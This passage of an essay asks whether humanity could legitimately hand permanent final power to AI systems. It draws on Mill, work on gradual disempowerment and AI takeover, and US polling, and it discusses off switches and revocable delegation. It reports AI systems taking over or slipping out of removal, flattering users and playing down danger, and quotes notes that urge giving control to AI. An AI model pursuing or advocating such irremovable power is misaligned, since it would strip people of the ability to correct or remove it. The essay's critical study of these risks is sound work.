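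Majorities settle most public questions, and the losers usually accept this because they can try again. A party that loses an election over taxes may win the next one and cut them. But after a vote to give machines final power, the losers could never reverse the result, and neither could supporters who changed their minds. Some constitutions bar majorities from making decisions like this. In 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it, and the constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles. If one country's voters approved machines that would come to rule the whole planet, they would also be deciding for billions of people who had no vote.

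People not yet born cannot agree to anything. Parents choose a child's language and country without asking, and few people think this wrongs the child, who can later learn another language or emigrate. A permanent handover to machines would leave later generations no such way out. Thomas Jefferson raised a similar worry about ordinary laws in a 1789 letter, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after nineteen years, roughly the length of a generation by his calculation.

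People born under machine rule could object to it even if they owed their existence to it. The child of two enslaved people who met on a plantation owes his existence to slavery, and he can still object to being a slave. This is a reply to defenders of the handover who might appeal to the nonidentity problem.

The objection is weaker against peaceful replacement. Shiller rules out forcing extinction on anyone who objects, and couples who decide not to have children are deciding about their own lives. As long as people who want children can have them and raise them in freedom, nobody has made the choice for them.

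### Mill on selling oneself

Even if everyone alive agreed to be ruled by machines, their consent might not be enough. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society should leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves, but it makes an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill approved of the law's refusal to recognise such a contract because the man would be giving up all future use of his liberty.

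1. Society lets a person make his own choices out of respect for his liberty, and his choosing something is evidence that he finds it at least bearable.
2. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.
3. He therefore defeats the purpose of letting him make his own choices.
4. From then on, the fact that he remains a slave is no evidence that he wants to be one.
5. Respect for liberty therefore cannot require society to let him be "free not to be free".

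The fourth step applies directly to the port city. If its residents can dismiss their machines but never do, this is fair evidence that they are satisfied. In kind custody, the same inaction is very weak evidence of satisfaction, because people could not dismiss the machines.

The comparison is looser in other respects, because a slave loses control of his work, home and family, while people in kind custody could still marry whom they liked and change jobs. Mill accepted that people continually have to give up some freedom in ordinary life, as when they leave punishment to the courts. But citizens can reform their courts, whereas people in kind custody would need the machines' permission even for the freedoms they kept. Mill's argument therefore applies more strongly to a handover of all final power than to the permanent loss of a few public services.

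Mill does allow other choices that people can't take back. He says that if a bridge is merely dangerous, a bystander may warn a man who wants to cross it but may not stop him, even though drowning would end his liberty too. But that man risks only his own life. Mill also says, with husbands and fathers in mind, that a man should not be free to do as he likes when he acts for someone else, "under the pretext that the affairs of another are his own affairs". A generation that gave away final power would be acting for all its descendants, so in this respect the case against a species selling itself is stronger than the case against one man doing so.

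Mill's remedy is harder to apply to rule by machines. A court can refuse to return a runaway slave to the man who bought him, but no court could cancel a contract with machines that nobody can overrule, so people would have to refuse the contract in the first place.

### Waiting and its costs

A successionist may be unmoved by Mill because he expects the handover to be good. He could still be mistaken, and a mistake is worse if nobody can undo it. Suppose a handover has a probability *p* of turning out well, with a gain of *G*, and otherwise causes a loss of *L*. If people wait until they know which to expect, they avoid the loss but pay a cost of *D* for the delay. The two choices are worth

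handing over now: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

waiting: *pG* − *D*

so waiting is better whenever *D* < (1 − *p*)*L*. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a good result, and who puts the possible loss at 100, should wait if the delay costs less than 10. This assumes that people will learn the answer by waiting. If they learned nothing, they would pay for the delay and get nothing in return.

The formula also gives successionists a reason to care about revocability. If people could take power back as soon as the machines went wrong, *L* would be small and there would be little need to wait. Anyone who wants to hand over power soon should therefore want the first handover to be reversible.

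Moral views can improve over time. In 1750 most British politicians saw nothing wrong with the slave trade. If they had given final power to machines that permanently shared their values, Parliament could not have abolished the trade in 1807. Machines that could revise their values might have abolished it sooner, but people could not have forced them to.

Delay can do irreversible harm too. About 60 million people die each year, and if machines could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million preventable deaths. Nobody would have asked those people whether they agreed to wait. Human governments might also start a war that nobody survives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and warns that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to AI that shares people's goals.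 It compares leaving decisions to humans with letting a ten-year-old make big ones, though ten-year-olds get to make those decisions when they grow up.

Most of the benefits do not require a permanent handover, because machines that people could dismiss could cure the same diseases. Keeping the machines removable would sacrifice only what they could not do without final power, such as stopping a government from starting a war or overruling voters who dismissed them by mistake. Someone who thinks a catastrophic war is likely may still find that too much to give up.

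### Losing power without deciding to

People may never face a clear choice about whether to hand power to machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence through many small changes, even if no machine ever tried to seize power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because these systems need people to run. People also steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but may underestimate how much the systems' dependence on people matters because they have never lived without it.

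A woman can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns a wage herself. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and that labour's share had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and, with it, much of their influence over what the economy produces. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Skills might disappear before the machines were ready, because few people will spend years learning a job they expect a machine to take.

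Culture has also depended on people. When an ideology ruined the community that held it, the ideology tended to disappear too. AIs could keep such an ideology going without human believers, and could test thousands of versions to find the most persuasive. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of AI helping to spread a cultural pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and people later found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

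Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens some leverage even where there are no elections. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and are often less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on machines for its police and army would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to recommend, draft and explain laws.

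The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but they would depend on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

Disempowerment can be absolute, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs, or relative, in which people may grow richer while their share of decisions shrinks. Relative disempowerment could leave people in something close to benevolent custody. For example, a port city's council might buy cheaper electricity from a machine-run company. The local engineering college might then close for lack of students, and some years later the last trained engineer would retire. Every step could be legal and popular without anyone ever asking the residents whether they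 wanted rulers they could not remove, so their agreement to each step would not amount to consent to the result.

The online notes express doubt that everyone would lose power this way. People would still own shares and land after their wages disappeared, and could tax whatever AIs earned. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. They are few enough to agree on a response, and would get plenty of warning if their AIs were truthful. The writer therefore thinks power is much more likely to end up with a small group of humans, and expects people to be able to handle gradual problems as they appear.

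This is a good objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but the residents of the port city would still have no say, whether machines or their owners made the final decisions. The writer also tried to make the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, people come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, so they might not respond to gradual problems in time.

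### What people would lose

"Losing power" can mean several things. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power *over* others, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things. One person's power over another need not be objectionable. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but he does so with their consent and for their benefit. One person can also gain power to do things without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more powerful, and so do the patients who recover.

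Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses this distinction to describe three forms of disempowerment. The first is *domination*, which he understands much as Pettit does. The second is *incapacitation*, which means losing the ability to build a good life, for example because people can no longer get food or form friendships. The third is *disenfranchisement*, which humanity suffers to the extent that it loses influence over the direction of civilisation.

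Kind custody by definition gives people a good life, which rules out most incapacitation, but it still involves disenfranchisement and, on Pettit's view, domination. Bales also describes a case that separates disenfranchisement from domination. Suppose humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody need interfere with the humans, but they have a say in almost nothing that happens from then on. This may not bother someone who cares only about running her own town, but someone who hoped that humanity would shape the distant future has lost almost everything she hoped for.

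Bales is sceptical that AI will take over, and mostly leaves open how bad these losses would be. But he notes in a footnote that if AIs with moral status already existed and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. That would not make the outcome desirable beforehand, when people were still deciding whether to create such AIs. People may therefore be entitled to refuse now, even if their descendants would have no right to take the power back from such a majority.

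### What the public wants

The main surveys have asked Americans about building superhuman AI, not about leaving the world to it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The survey's description of superhuman AI was systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and it included both supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

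In a poll reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superintelligence. Another 34 per cent would allow its development only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Sixty-five per cent saw the replacement of human decision-making as a good reason not to build it, almost as many as the 66 per cent who said the same of possible human extinction. But 58 per cent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it.

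The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published the survey. Its president, Max Tegmark, says in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure appears to include everyone, even people who were undecided, except the 5 per cent who supported fast, unregulated development.

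The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in online panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026 with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 per cent that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. These figures may be somewhat high, because people tend to agree with survey statements. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66 per cent preferred the standards and 21 per cent the ban. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban.

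These results suggest that most Americans would accept very capable machines if people could control them. A survey is not consent, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. But the results do not support the claim that the public has agreed to permanent machine rule. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in", but did not say how to measure that buy-in. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, as Reason magazine reported that November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

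### What revocable delegation would need

Voters who want an off switch want something like revocable delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that delegating a great deal to machines is not permanent disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, something to replace the machines with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control also requires that people can change their goals, find out what is happening, and act on it with enough force to overcome obstacles. In kind custody, the council set a new goal when it voted to take back the power stations, but had no means of achieving it.

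People would need to stay able to do the machines' work, even if badly. Mill saw the danger of losing this ability in Russia, where the Tsar could send any official to Siberia but couldn't govern without the officials or against their will. He added that revolutions often change little because nobody else can do the bureaucrats' jobs. The port city could guard against this by having its engineers run the power stations without machines for one week every year. The drills would be expensive and probably cause some blackouts, but residents would find out whether they could manage without the machines while the machines were still there to help.

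They would also need information that did not come only from the machines. If the council learned about the electricity supply only from the system that ran it, the council might never know it had a reason to intervene. It could keep separate meters that people read themselves, and hire AIs from rival makers to check one another, though those AIs might share the same faults. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

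The means of removal would have to work in practice. The AI Policy Institute describes three ways to control AI: restricting access to the specialised chips it needs, limiting or withdrawing the model, and cutting off its electricity, network connection or buildings. A switch that also shut down the hospitals would be almost useless, because no responsible council would use it. The city would need a way to remove the machines from one service at a time, with people or simpler systems ready to take over. Even this would meet Sparrow's demand that power remain open to challenge only if the machines could not outwit the people removing them.

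The contract could also expire. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal services should bind people only for a limited time. If the machines' authority lapsed every ten years unless the residents renewed it, those who wanted to keep the machines would have to win a vote, and each renewal would be new evidence of consent. But if the engineers had forgotten how to run the power stations, the residents would have to vote yes whatever they thought of the machines.

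Competition from other cities could make all this harder to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues warn that places that limit AI to protect human influence may fall behind places that do not. If a neighbouring port stopped its drills and sold cheaper electricity, factories might move there. The residents would then have to persuade the other port to resume its drills, accept being poorer, or give up their own drills.
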